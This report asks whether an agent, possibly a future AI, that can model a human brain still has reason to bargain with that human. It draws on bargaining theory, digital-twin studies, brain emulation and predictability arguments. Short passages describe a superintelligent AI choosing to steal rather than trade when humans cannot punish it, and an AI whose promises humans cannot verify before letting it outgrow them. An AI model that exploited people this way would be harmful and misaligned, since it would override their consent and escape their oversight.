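# Whether an agent that can model a human brain still has reason to bargain with that human

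## The question and the terms it uses

Bargaining is how two parties who could both gain from a deal settle its terms. Suppose a woman named Aruna owns a house that an agent wants to buy. Before speaking to her, the agent can run a model of her that accurately predicts her reply to any offer, in any wording. It could rehearse the negotiation in private, find the lowest price she would take, and offer that price. It might even skip the conversation and act on the answer it knows she would have given. Does such an agent still have reason to bargain with her, ask for her consent, or respect what she wants? Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have discussed this question with a future AI system as the agent, but it applies equally to an agent that isn't a machine.

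In this report, the modeller is the agent that has the predictive model. Its model yields Aruna's response function, the full list of what she would do in reply to each possible offer or message. Two kinds of model could yield that list. A behavioural model predicts what she will do without reproducing how her brain produces it, as a lender's statistics predict who will miss a payment. An emulation is a running copy of her brain's causal workings, detailed enough to behave as her brain would. Either will do for setting a price if its forecasts are right. The difference becomes serious if an emulation has moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake, because a modeller that tests a thousand insulting offers on it may then have mistreated someone.

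### One deal, worked through

Aruna and her house come from Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000), where the buyer is Mohan, an ordinary person with no model of anybody. Aruna would sell for £50,000 or more, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. These figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. If they make no deal, Aruna keeps the house and Mohan keeps his money, which is the disagreement point. A sale creates a surplus of £20,000, the difference between what the house is worth to him and to her. Any price between their reservation values leaves both better off than no sale, so both want to trade, but Aruna wants a higher price and Mohan a lower one.

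Nothing so far picks a price. The best-known way to pick one is the Nash bargaining solution. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, measured each side's gain from the disagreement point and showed that, under a few conditions, the two should settle on the deal that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. At a price $p$ Aruna gains $p - 50{,}000$ and Mohan gains $70{,}000 - p$, so the quantity to maximise is

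$$(p - 50{,}000)(70{,}000 - p).$$

Its derivative is $120{,}000 - 2p$, which is zero at $p$ = £60,000. Each side then gains £10,000 and the product is 100 million. At £55,000 the gains would be £5,000 and £15,000, and the product would be 75 million. Muthoo also arrives at £60,000 for two equally impatient bargainers.

Nash derived the rule of maximising the product of the two sides' gains. He required that no other available deal be better for both sides, that removing unchosen deals leave the choice unchanged, and that two sides in symmetrical positions gain equally. Because utility has no natural unit, he could rescale each side's gains so that the deal with the largest product became (1, 1), a gain of 1 for each side. No available deal can then have gains that add to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and (1, 1) would give a product above 1. All the available deals therefore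 fit inside a larger, symmetrical set bounded by the line where the gains add to 2. In that larger set, (1, 1) is the only efficient deal that gives both sides equal gains, so it must be the choice. It is also available in the original set, so it remains the choice when the extra deals are removed.

Nash assumed that each side fully knows the other's tastes, so neither has anything to learn about what the other wants, yet there is still a surplus to divide. He also considered only situations in which neither side can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent, which excludes a buyer who moves in without the seller's agreement. But he assumed that both sides have this knowledge and are equally skilled at bargaining. A modeller knows Aruna's reservation value, while she may know nothing of the modeller's, so an equal split doesn't predict what would happen between them.

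If Mohan would have offered Aruna £50,001 had he known her reservation value, but offers £56,000 because he does not, the extra £5,999 is her information rent. An information rent is the share of the surplus that a person gets only because the other side does not know their reservation value. The price can also change without either side learning anything about the other's reservation value. Muthoo describes a buyer so desperate for a house that he pays £69,000, and a housing market that may pick up during the haggling. If a rise in the market would leave Aruna with a profit of £3,000 from another buyer and Mohan with £7,000 from another house, only £10,000 of the surplus remains to bargain over, and the acceptable prices run from £53,000 to £63,000.

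### What bargaining does

A negotiation does several jobs at once, and whether a forecast of Aruna's replies could take over each of them is a separate matter.

Bargaining reveals what each side would accept. Plain statements are poor evidence of that, since a seller gains by overstating the lowest price she would accept. Muthoo gives the case of a union that cannot see whether its employer's revenue is high or low. The firm would claim low revenue either way, so the union cannot rely much on what it says. But a firm with high revenue has more reason to pay to avert a long strike, so a firm that endures one has shown that its revenue is low. The union might have learned the same thing at less cost from the firm's accounts, and an agent that can model a human brain is in the position of a union that has those accounts.

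Bargaining also divides the surplus. Even when everybody knows that Aruna would take as little as £50,000 and Mohan would pay up to £70,000, they must still divide the £20,000 difference, and the two limits alone do not determine how. The price also depends on patience and on commitment, which means fixing one's future conduct so that it will not change. Muthoo borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling in which union officials stir up their members over a $2 wage until the officials would lose their posts if they accepted less. Management, seeing this, may give in.

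Most deals require someone to do something later. If the buyer takes the keys now and pays over ten years, Aruna needs grounds to expect the payments, so the two sides also negotiate deposits and penalties. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, describes a harder case. Humans who could still shut down a young AI let it become far more capable than they are, in return for a promise to spend a good part of the universe's resources on a future they would like. The supplement argues that the deal fails even if this particular AI could bind itself, because humans cannot tell an AI that will keep its word from one that will not. The humans lack knowledge of the AI, and they would not gain it if the AI modeled them better.

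A negotiation that ends in agreement also gives the buyer Aruna's consent, which is different from knowledge of her price. The law sometimes requires one without the other. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes two ways of protecting what a person holds. Under a property rule, the holder can veto a sale, so a buyer must offer a price she accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take the thing by paying a value set by the state, even if the holder would have asked for more. The paper's case for liability rules includes a town whose 100,000 citizens would pay an average of $100 each for a park, or $10 million in all. The land belongs to 1,000 owners who value their parcels at $8,000 each, or $8 million in all. If enough owners hold out for a share of the $2 million difference, the total asking price exceeds $10 million and the park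 isn't built. A public authority can break the deadlock by setting the price.

Calabresi and Melamed argue that charging a robber the value of what he took is not enough. A set value only approximates what the thing was worth to its owner, so the robber's willingness to pay it does not show that the thing is worth more to him. The penalty has to be higher, to stop people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever they like. This argument depends on not knowing the owner's valuation. A modeller would know it, though a court judging its conduct might not. If it would be wrong for the modeller to move into the house and leave £50,001 on the doormat, even if it were certain of its figure and the court were convinced, the wrong must have another explanation.

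### Four meanings of "pointless"

The idea that an accurate model defeats bargaining goes back at least to September 2000, when Darin Sunley, a contributor to an internet mailing list, wrote that nobody can win a negotiation against "something that quite rightly views you as a deterministic process". He pictured an AI testing its remarks on a trillion high-fidelity simulations of a human in the time the human took to draw a breath. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, agreed in a reply on the same list, *Re* (Yudkowsky 2000), but thought the trillion simulations unnecessary. He argued that the chess computer Deep Blue examined vastly more moves than Garry Kasparov, yet the two were about evenly matched because Kasparov used the regularities of the game. A mind somewhat above the human level could likewise use the regularities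 of human emotion and intuition, so a behavioural model would be enough.

Sunley's claim was about winning. Aruna may lose the haggle badly, sell at £50,500, and still be better off than with no sale. Calling bargaining pointless is a stronger claim. It can mean four different things, and each can be true while the other three are false.

Talking with the human may teach the modeller nothing. A customer buying bread at a marked price already knows exactly what the shopkeeper will accept. But the customer still needs the bread and owes the shopkeeper money for it, and the shopkeeper still profits from the sale.

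The human may have nothing to gain from bargaining. Suppose Aruna is selling her house, and a creditor will seize every pound she receives above £50,000, so haggling cannot make her richer. A buyer who has no model of her brain still has reasons to bargain with her. He may learn the lowest price she would accept by asking, he needs her cooperation to get the house, and he has no right to take it without asking.

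The modeller may not need the human. A farmer who has bought a harvester can do without the labourer who used to bring in the crop. He may not know what wage she would accept now. She would gain from a job, and he still owes her ordinary respect for her home and her person.

The modeller may owe the human nothing and still have reason to bargain. Police who negotiate with a kidnapper don't owe him a deal, but they learn from talking to him, he may benefit, and they need him to open the door.

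Being able to predict a person is different from being able to do without her, though the two are easily confused. The saying that humans don't trade with ants, offered as a warning about AI, is mostly about need. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) summarises the reasoning behind the saying as "Why negotiate when you can steal?" and rejects most of it. Grace argues that trade creates value by matching one side's wants with the other's abilities, and that a stronger party cannot take most services by force. By Grace's rough estimate, a colony of ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. People do not hire ants because they cannot tell the ants what they want, whereas humans and an AI could communicate. Grace accepts that AI systems may eventually do everything humans can do, in which case the usefulness of humans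 would be in doubt even if the two could communicate.

Power is a further matter again, as a small model by an economist makes clear. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines an AI far more able than any human that wants zinc, which humans own, and gives no weight to human welfare. It moves first. If it buys the zinc it gets a payoff $E_a$. If it steals, the humans can do nothing, which leaves it with $S_a$, or they can pay to recover the zinc and punish it, which leaves it with $-P_a$. The payoffs rank

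$$S_a > E_a > -P_a.$$

The standard way to solve such a game is to start from the last move. The AI steals if the humans would rather accept the loss than bear the further losses of punishing it, and trades if they would rather punish. It predicts their response perfectly in both cases, and its choice depends on what that response would be. Thompson then removes the sanctions and finds other restraints on the AI: humans may flee to a rival AI, a patient ruler gains more by leaving its subjects productive, and nobody can steal goods that humans have not yet made. These results depend on the assumed payoffs and on humans having something worth taking or buying. Still, the example shows that whether a strong party can predict a weak one is a separate question from whether it will trade.

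### The argument in premises

The case for the view that bargaining is pointless can now go into three premises.

1. An agent can model a human well enough to know what that human would do in reply to any offer or message.
2. The model supplies everything the modeller could get by bargaining.
3. The modeller has no further reason to bargain.

So bargaining with the human is pointless for the modeller.

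Premise 2 covers whatever the modeller wants from the exchange, and premise 3 covers any other reason to bargain, such as a duty to ask. The phrase "well enough" links the first two premises, because how good the model must be depends on what premise 2 requires of it. A model that only predicts whether Aruna would accept £52,000 can be much less capable than a copy that could do her job. The word "pointless" in the conclusion also needs care. An agent that already has Aruna's complete response function learns nothing about her replies by hearing them, almost by definition. Showing that the agent does not need her, or owes her nothing, takes further argument.

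Premise 1 depends on how well anyone can model a human, now and in principle, and that evidence comes next. Premise 2 follows, and it depends on what a modeller gains from knowing an answer in advance, whether being predictable can help a person, whether one-way prediction can support promises and trust, and whether a model can replace the person. The simplest setting for the first of these questions is the ultimatum game, in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Premise 3 belongs to ethics. It raises the questions of whether predicted consent (a reliable forecast that a person would agree if asked) can stand in for asking, whether anyone has reason to respect motives that a model can predict, and what moral status the model itself might have. Forced uploading, which means scanning a person's brain and running an emulation of it without that person's agreement, is an extreme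 case of the question about consent.

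## How well a human can be modelled, now and in principle

Premise 1 requires more than the everyday ability to predict people. A neighbour may know that Aruna will turn down £30,000 for her house, but that predicts only one act. To choose the best offer, a modeller needs her whole response function, because it has to compare her replies to every offer it could make. An emulation of her brain would give those replies if the modeller ran it once for each offer. It would also predict much that a buyer doesn't need to know, such as how she would react to the smell of rain.

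Nobody could learn the response function just by watching Aruna. Prices from £50,000 to £70,000 in steps of £100 make 201 possible offers. If the buyer can also choose among 12 moving dates and 5 sizes of deposit, there are 12,060, not counting differences in wording. Aruna has probably sold a house only once or twice. Her reply may also depend on earlier offers, since £55,000 sounds generous after £40,000 but low after £60,000. So a model has to predict her replies to offers nobody has made her, and a fair test of premise 1 has to use questions unlike the ones used to build the model.

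### Language models as stand-ins for particular people

Most of the direct evidence comes from studies of digital twins, in which researchers give a large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text) information about one real person and instruct it to answer as that person would. A digital twin of this kind models the person's behaviour without copying their brain.

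Park and colleagues' *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) made the method well known. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for two hours, and the researchers put each transcript, about 6,500 words long, into the language model's instructions. The twins then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, and the researchers compared their answers with the people's own.

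When people repeat a survey after two weeks, some of their answers change because of a mood, a careless click or a real change of mind. Park and colleagues therefore had the participants repeat the survey and divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If a person gives the same answer 80% of the time and the twin matches 68% of the answers, the twin scores 0.85. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report in *Synthetic Personalities* that twins with both interviews and survey answers scored 0.86 on the General Social Survey, against 0.74 for twins that had only demographic facts. The twins did worst on economic games, the closest thing in the study to bargaining, in which people decide how to share money or whether to trust a partner with it. The score on those games was 0.66.

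Dividing the twin's accuracy by the person's consistency is fair to the twin, because no survey-based model could be expected to predict a careless click. But a buyer loses money on the actual error, whatever its cause. For example, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports on twins from Twin-2K-500, a public collection of answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions each. The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, or about 87.7% of what the people achieved when they answered again. These figures imply that the people scored about 82%. That is not an upper limit for every possible model, because a modeller that could read Aruna's mood on the day of the sale might predict her better than her own answers from two weeks earlier would.

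Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. In 19 new preregistered studies, they put the same questions to people from Twin-2K-500 and to each person's twin, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. Each twin had all of its human's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters, including personality tests, economic choices and a 40-question pricing study. Accuracy here is one minus the average error divided by the range of the answer scale, so a twin that answers 6 on a scale of 1 to 7 when the human answers 5 scores 0.833.

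The table below gives Peng and colleagues' results for different amounts of personal information. The last column converts accuracy into pounds, assuming the twins would be equally accurate at placing Aruna's lowest price on a scale from £50,000 to £70,000. Nobody has tested them on that task, so the column gives only a rough sense of the amounts involved.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers | Average miss on a £20,000 scale |
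|---|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 | £5,040 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 | £5,080 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 | £5,320 |
| None (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.001 | £7,420 |

Nearly two and a half hours of questions about a person would be worth £40 to the buyer. The difference in accuracy between the full twin and the demographic twin is small enough that it could be due to chance. Most of the improvement over random answers comes from knowing how people in general respond.

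The correlation column is more useful to a bargainer because it shows whether the twins give higher answers for the people who answered higher. Guessing the average for everybody can score well on accuracy without revealing how people differ. The full twins do better here than the demographic ones, but their correlation of 0.197 is weak. Its square is about 0.04, so their answers account for roughly 4% of the variation between people on a typical question. Peng and colleagues also found that twins vary less than humans do and behave too rationally. A bargainer relying on an overly rational twin would probably underestimate how often people reject a low offer out of anger.

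Kinzinger and Hartmann got much better results than Peng and colleagues. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for 41 years, and scored more than 2.1 million of the twins' answers to 183 held-out questions. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.590. Raw records of a person's past answers worked better than a written summary of the person, and more information helped, though with diminishing returns. Part of the gap between the two sets of results may come from the questions. The panel covers jobs, family and household equipment, and a person's answers to one part of such a survey help a lot in predicting their answers to another. Peng and colleagues used new studies with new material, which is closer to predicting how a person will respond to an unfamiliar offer.

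A model can predict a group's average behaviour well without predicting individuals well. Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and found that digital twins could reproduce the average effect while giving little information about which people departed from it. They point out that randomly shuffling the simulated answers among the people would leave the averages unchanged but remove any information about each individual. A chain of shops could use such a model to set its prices, but a buyer bargaining with Aruna could not use it to find out whether she would take less than the typical seller. Newer language models and richer information improved some of the study's measures, but did not reliably improve those that depend on individuals.

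Writing samples have done no better than questionnaires. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave people's Facebook posts to four families of language models and had the models answer a 60-question personality test as those people. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and longer samples did not steadily reduce the error. The models did best with people near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or very low scores, their estimates often stayed close to the centre. This is a serious fault in a bargaining model, because a buyer cannot use general knowledge to estimate what sellers with unusual preferences will accept. The study tested GPT-4 and other models that were old by 2026, so it is weak evidence of what a current system could do with the same posts.

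Two findings that Kinzinger and Hartmann review suggest that further training on people's choices might improve predictions. Brand and colleagues found in 2023 that off-the-shelf GPT models often misestimated what people would pay for a product, sometimes in the wrong direction, and that further training on people's choices within that product category largely corrected this. Binz and colleagues trained a language model, Centaur, further on ten million choices by more than 60,000 people in psychology experiments, and it predicted new participants better and carried over to new tasks. The same research group later found that training a language model to be a helpful assistant makes its choices less like people's. The results for twins may therefore be weak partly because twins are usually built from assistants. Those results show that no published method yields Aruna's response function, but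 her past behaviour may still contain the information needed to find it.

### Emulations and scans

Opinions differ on whether past behaviour could ever be enough to model a person. In the mailing-list reply from 2000, Yudkowsky expected the regularities of human emotion to suffice. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a reason for doubt with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it, so many different brains could have written the same pages.

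Whether this matters to a buyer depends on the offer. Two quite different brains might respond identically to every cash offer for a house, so a buyer offering only cash doesn't need to know which of the two it faces. But suppose the buyer offers Aruna £52,000 and a piano that her family sold when she was nine, and no record mentions the piano. With only a behavioural model, the buyer would have to guess what the piano is worth to her, but it could in principle find out from an emulation.

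Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work of emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring and building a working model from the two. They found that all three had advanced greatly since 2008 but that large gaps remained. No method had yet recorded individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal, from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers had complete wiring maps of the roundworm and the adult fruit fly. The cost of tracing one neuron had fallen from about $16,500 for the roundworm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, tracing the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. A wiring map alone would not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to work out what neurons do from how they connect.

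Current methods of mapping every connection in a brain also destroy it. Technicians fix the brain chemically after death and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. A modeller that learned Aruna's price this way could not then make her an offer, because she would be dead. Scanners that work on living people cannot pick out single neurons.

The costs may keep falling. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping the mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with $7 billion to $21 billion for human checking alone, and argues that newer techniques could do the whole job in about five years for $100 million. Its author once found brain emulation absurd, but now thinks it plausible that the essay's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer.

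Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to modelling a particular brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons. It doesn't represent any particular mouse, because its builders used databases that pool measurements from many mice. A separate team used brain scans to help set up a network of 86 billion neurons, as many as a human has. According to *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, from The Brighter Side of News, this network doesn't replicate any particular person's brain either, because measurements of one living brain can determine only a tiny part of so large a model.

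A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick treats measurement as the central problem. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human* summarises its proposal to rank brain models by how finely, completely and often researchers can measure the brain. By that standard, modelling the roundworm's 302 neurons is achievable, whereas a full map of the connections in a human brain is beyond present technique and budgets. Zhang and her co-authors expect human models to combine detailed maps of small regions, statistical estimates for larger ones and scans of the whole brain. They also want the model to be updated as learning, illness and age change the brain. A model used for bargaining would need updating too, because a perfect copy of Aruna from last spring would not include the fact that she has since found a job in another city.

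Two projects in the news in November 2026 are further from premise 1 than they sound. Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain on 2 November. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or some 140 hours each, and to train one AI model on all of it. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten rounds of experiments, beginning with people who watch and listen to natural scenes and describe them. Later recordings will cover decision-making, as Monitor's *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov* reports, so the project may eventually provide evidence about choice. For now it is a plan to gather data. Meta's *Introducing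 TRIBE v2* (2026) presents an existing model of a similar kind, which predicts brain activity in response to sights and sounds. A buyer would still need to work out from that activity whether a person would say yes or no.

The other project has made 6,986 digital brain twins of people aged 18 to 100 in 16 countries. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* reports that each person rested in a scanner while it tracked the changes in blood flow that accompany neural activity. The researchers then adjusted a model of 90 connected brain regions until its simulated scan resembled the real one. In a check on 2,018 people, models fitted to the individual matched that person's scan 12% better on average than models fitted to a group, and only 19 people showed no improvement, so the twins do capture something individual. But one of the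 researchers, Agustín Ibáñez, told a reporter for Perfil's *Científicos crean 7 mil gemelos digitales del cerebro para investigar tratamientos futuros* that they reproduce neither thoughts nor memories. They also provide no information about choices, because the people in the scanner made none and the model has no way to take in an offer. A buyer trying to guess Aruna's lowest price would probably do better with a few facts about her age, income and region.

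### Forecasts that reach the person

No existing system satisfies premise 1, but the argument requires only that some agent could. Several philosophers have argued that some obstacles to predicting human choices would remain even with better instruments.

Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, gave one such argument in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). Suppose that Aruna's brain is fully deterministic and that an observer has a complete and correct description of it, which implies that she will sell. If she comes to believe the description, it goes out of date, because a belief is a state of the brain and her brain has changed. The observer could prepare a version that would be correct if she believed it. But it would be correct only if she believed it, so she would make no mistake by rejecting it. MacKay concluded that there is no complete forecast of her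 choice that she ought to believe regardless of whether she does. He allowed that the observer may still predict her perfectly well without telling her the forecast, and a buyer with a private model is in that position.

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Michael Scriven tried to show that even a forecast kept secret from the person it describes can fail. He imagined a contrary person whose main aim is to do the opposite of whatever a predictor expects. If she has the same data, laws of behaviour and computing power as the predictor, she can work out the secret forecast and defy it. Since such people are possible, Scriven argued, some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle.

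David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the case may be impossible as he describes it. How much calculation the predictor needs depends on how much the contrary person does, and the other way round. Scriven assumes that both can have enough at the same time. Suppose, to take a simple case, that each has to calculate for an hour longer than the other in order to finish. If the predictor calculates for $p$ hours and the contrary person for $c$ hours, both succeed only if

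$$p \ge c + 1 \quad \text{and} \quad c \ge p + 1,$$

and no two numbers satisfy both conditions. One of them runs out of time. If it is the contrary person, she can be as defiant as she likes and the predictor will still be right. In Sunley's picture, where the AI runs a trillion simulations while the human draws a breath, there isn't much doubt who runs out of time.

In bargaining, though, Aruna may learn the forecast from the buyer's offer, without having to calculate it. If she knows that the buyer has a model of her and always offers a pound more than the least she would take, she can infer from an offer of £50,001 that the model predicted a minimum of £50,000, and she might refuse out of spite.

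A forecast can come true even if the people it describes hear it. Herbert Simon showed this for election polls in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954), and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed it for economic forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events* the same year. Publishing a poll may change how people vote, so a forecaster who ignores the effect will be wrong. But the forecaster can look for a figure that already allows for voters' reaction to it. Such a figure exists if the outcome lies between fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

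Suppose that the buyer tells Aruna what price she is about to ask, and that she leans against whatever she hears. For a forecast of $f$ pounds, she asks

$$R(f) = 87{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2}f.$$

If he forecasts £52,000, she asks for £61,000, and if he forecasts £64,000, she asks for £55,000, so both forecasts are wrong. But if he forecasts £58,000, she asks for £58,000, and the forecast is right even though she heard it and was trying to be difficult. More generally, a correct forecast exists whenever the outcome is a single number that stays within known limits and responds smoothly to the forecast. If the forecast is at the lower limit, the outcome cannot be below it, and if the forecast is at the upper limit, the outcome cannot be above it. The difference between forecast and outcome must therefore be zero somewhere in the range. Mathematicians call a forecast that equals its outcome a fixed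 point.

A yes-or-no choice has no intermediate outcome, so there may be no correct forecast to announce to the person making it. Suppose Aruna refuses whenever she hears "you will accept" and accepts whenever she hears "you will refuse". Both possible forecasts then make themselves false. The buyer might instead announce a probability $p$ that she will accept. If she reacts smoothly, accepting with probability $1 - p$, a forecast of one half is correct but doesn't help anyone predict her choice. If she instead accepts for certain whenever $p$ is below one half and refuses for certain otherwise, no announced probability is right. Simon's voters can't make every forecast wrong in this way as a group, because thousands of people with different tipping points produce a total that changes almost smoothly with the forecast.

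The paradox limits what a modeller can truthfully tell Aruna, but premise 1 concerns what it can know. The contrary Aruna still has a definite response function, and a modeller could know it. She refuses if told she will accept and accepts if told she will refuse. The modeller therefore has no honest forecast to give her, though it can get a sale by telling her she will refuse.

### Noise, chaos and states that nobody can copy

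The physics of the brain might limit what the modeller can know. The pores that let charged particles into a neuron open and close partly at random, and synapses, the junctions between neurons, often fail to pass signals on. Small disturbances can also spread. London and colleagues found in *Sensitivity to Perturbations in Vivo Implies High Noise and Suggests Rate Coding in Cortex* (2010) that one extra spike in a neuron in a rat's cortex led to about 28 further spikes in the neurons it connects to.

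In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially, so even much better measurement extends a forecast only a little. Suppose that an error in the model of a brain doubles every tenth of a second. Measuring the brain ten times more accurately would then extend the forecast by about a third of a second, because an error takes about 3.3 doublings to grow tenfold. Measuring it a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by about one second. If bargaining required the modeller to predict which neurons will fire a minute from now, premise 1 would be indefensible.

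It requires only what Aruna will say. Her spikes may be unpredictable while her choices are steady, and people's replies to repeated surveys, though far from identical, agree much more than chance would allow. Where noise does affect a choice, the response function becomes a list of probabilities, such as a 90% chance that she accepts £54,000. That is still enough to choose an offer, in the same way that an insurer can set a premium without knowing which drivers will crash. (Deliberate randomising, by someone who wants to keep the modeller guessing, raises different issues and comes up again in connection with promises.)

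In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how a modeller might be unable to work out even the probabilities of what a person will do. His argument starts from the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, under which no procedure can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Measuring the state doesn't help, because measurement generally disturbs it. Suppose that some of the particles that influence a brain are in states that go back to the early universe and that nobody has ever measured, and that the brain amplifies these small influences until they decide whether a neuron fires and, in the end, what the person does. A modeller then could not copy everything relevant. It could not even work out reliable odds, as it could for a coin toss, because the odds would depend on the unknown states.

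Aaronson presents the picture as a speculation that scientists could refute, for instance by building a machine that predicts people well from ordinary measurements. Its last step is the weakest for this report's question. To matter in a house sale, these quantum influences would have to change which neurons fire and, as a result, move Aruna's lowest price by enough for the buyer to notice.

### How much error a bargainer can afford

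How large that amount is depends on the surplus. Suppose the modeller forecasts that Aruna's reservation value is £50,000, and the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere within $e$ pounds of that. The house is worth £70,000 to the modeller, which makes a single offer of $x$ pounds above its forecast. For offers within the range of error, she accepts with probability $(x+e)/2e$, so the modeller's expected gain is

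$$(20{,}000 - x)\,\frac{x+e}{2e}.$$

Raising the offer makes a sale more likely but less profitable. The slope of this expression has the same sign as $20{,}000 - e - 2x$. If $e$ is at most a third of the surplus, about £6,667, the slope stays positive or zero up to $x = e$. The modeller then does best by adding the whole margin of error to its offer, and Aruna always accepts. With an error of up to £1,000, it offers £51,000 and gains £19,000, compared with £20,000 for a perfect forecast. With an error of up to £100, it gains just £100 less than with a perfect forecast. Ordinary neural noise therefore does little to protect Aruna, because it matters when she is nearly indifferent, and the modeller can avoid that by offering a little more.

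Present-day twins would miss by about £5,000 on average, using the conversion above, which corresponds to an error of up to £10,000 either way. The modeller's best offer is then £55,000. Aruna refuses it a quarter of the time, and the modeller's expected gain falls to £11,250. In practice, the modeller could make a higher offer after a refusal, but it would then be haggling.

Errors also add up over a conversation. A model that predicts each of Aruna's replies correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right. An agent that uses the model while bargaining with her can correct its predictions after every reply, so it never needs to look far ahead. An agent that instead simulates the whole negotiation and acts on the result gets no such corrections, so it needs a much better model.

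Adding a margin to an offer works because more money almost always makes a seller more willing. No similar adjustment reliably makes a remark more persuasive. If the modeller isn't sure whether a remark about Aruna's late mother will soften her or end the conversation, it can't reduce the risk by saying slightly more. Premise 1 covers any offer or message, so a model good enough to set a price may still fall well short of what the premise requires.

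## What a modeller gains from knowing someone's answer in advance

The value of advance knowledge is easiest to see in a game without haggling, such as the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

Zamir (2000) reports in *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining* that offers average about 40% of the sum and that responders typically refuse offers far below half. If responders cared only about money, they would accept a single cent, and proposers who expected this would offer one. Proposers are generous partly out of prudence. In the American sessions of a four-country experiment that Zamir helped to run, proposers offered 300 points out of 1,000 on 15 occasions, and responders accepted only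 four times. The offer therefore earned proposers about 187 points on average, compared with 700 when it was accepted. An even split was the most profitable offer in those sessions, and by the last round it was also the most common.

In a later experiment, Winter and Zamir secretly mixed in computer players that accepted low offers, and the most common offer from the human proposers fell to 30 or even 20 points out of 100. These proposers had learned how responders in general behave, whereas a modeller knows what the particular responder it faces will do.

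### Ten dollars to split

Suppose the sum is $10 and the responder's minimum is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $8. A proposer who doesn't know the minimum and offers $x$ dollars gets a deal with probability $x/8$, and so earns on average

$$(10 - x)\,\frac{x}{8}.$$

Suppose a proposer offers a responder a share of $10, and the smallest offer the responder will accept is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $8. A proposer who doesn't know this minimum does best by offering $5. Five responders in eight accept, so the proposer earns $3.125 on average. A modeller offers each responder exactly their minimum, which averages $4, so every responder accepts and the modeller keeps $6 on average.

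Someone whose minimum is $3 would have received $5 from the ignorant proposer but receives $3 from the modeller, losing an information rent of $2. Someone whose minimum is $7 would have refused $5 but makes a deal with the modeller. Of the modeller's extra $2.875 per game, $1.5625 comes from information rents and $1.3125 from deals that would otherwise have failed.

Responders get more cash on average from the modeller, $4 compared with $3.125. But the deal leaves them no better off by their own standards, because the modeller pays each of them only their minimum, the amount at which they don't mind whether the deal happens. If Aruna's house is worth £50,000 to her, a payment of £50,000 only replaces it. Similarly, a responder who would rather have nothing than $6.99 gains little or nothing by accepting $7. When the modeller saves a deal that would otherwise have failed, the modeller gets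 all the gain from it.

Economists call the same practice in shops perfect price discrimination, which Arthur Pigou described in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A shop with a single price loses customers who would have paid more than the goods cost to supply but less than the price. It also undercharges customers who would have paid more than the price. A shop that knew the most each customer would pay could charge exactly that, and sell to everyone willing to pay more than the goods cost to supply.

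People hide how much they want a deal to protect their information rents, and language models sometimes do the same. In the simulated supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers with more to gain imitated buyers with less to gain in about 14% of their turns on average, while the reverse happened in about 1%. This kind of bluff doesn't work against an agent that already knows how the bluffer would respond to any offer.

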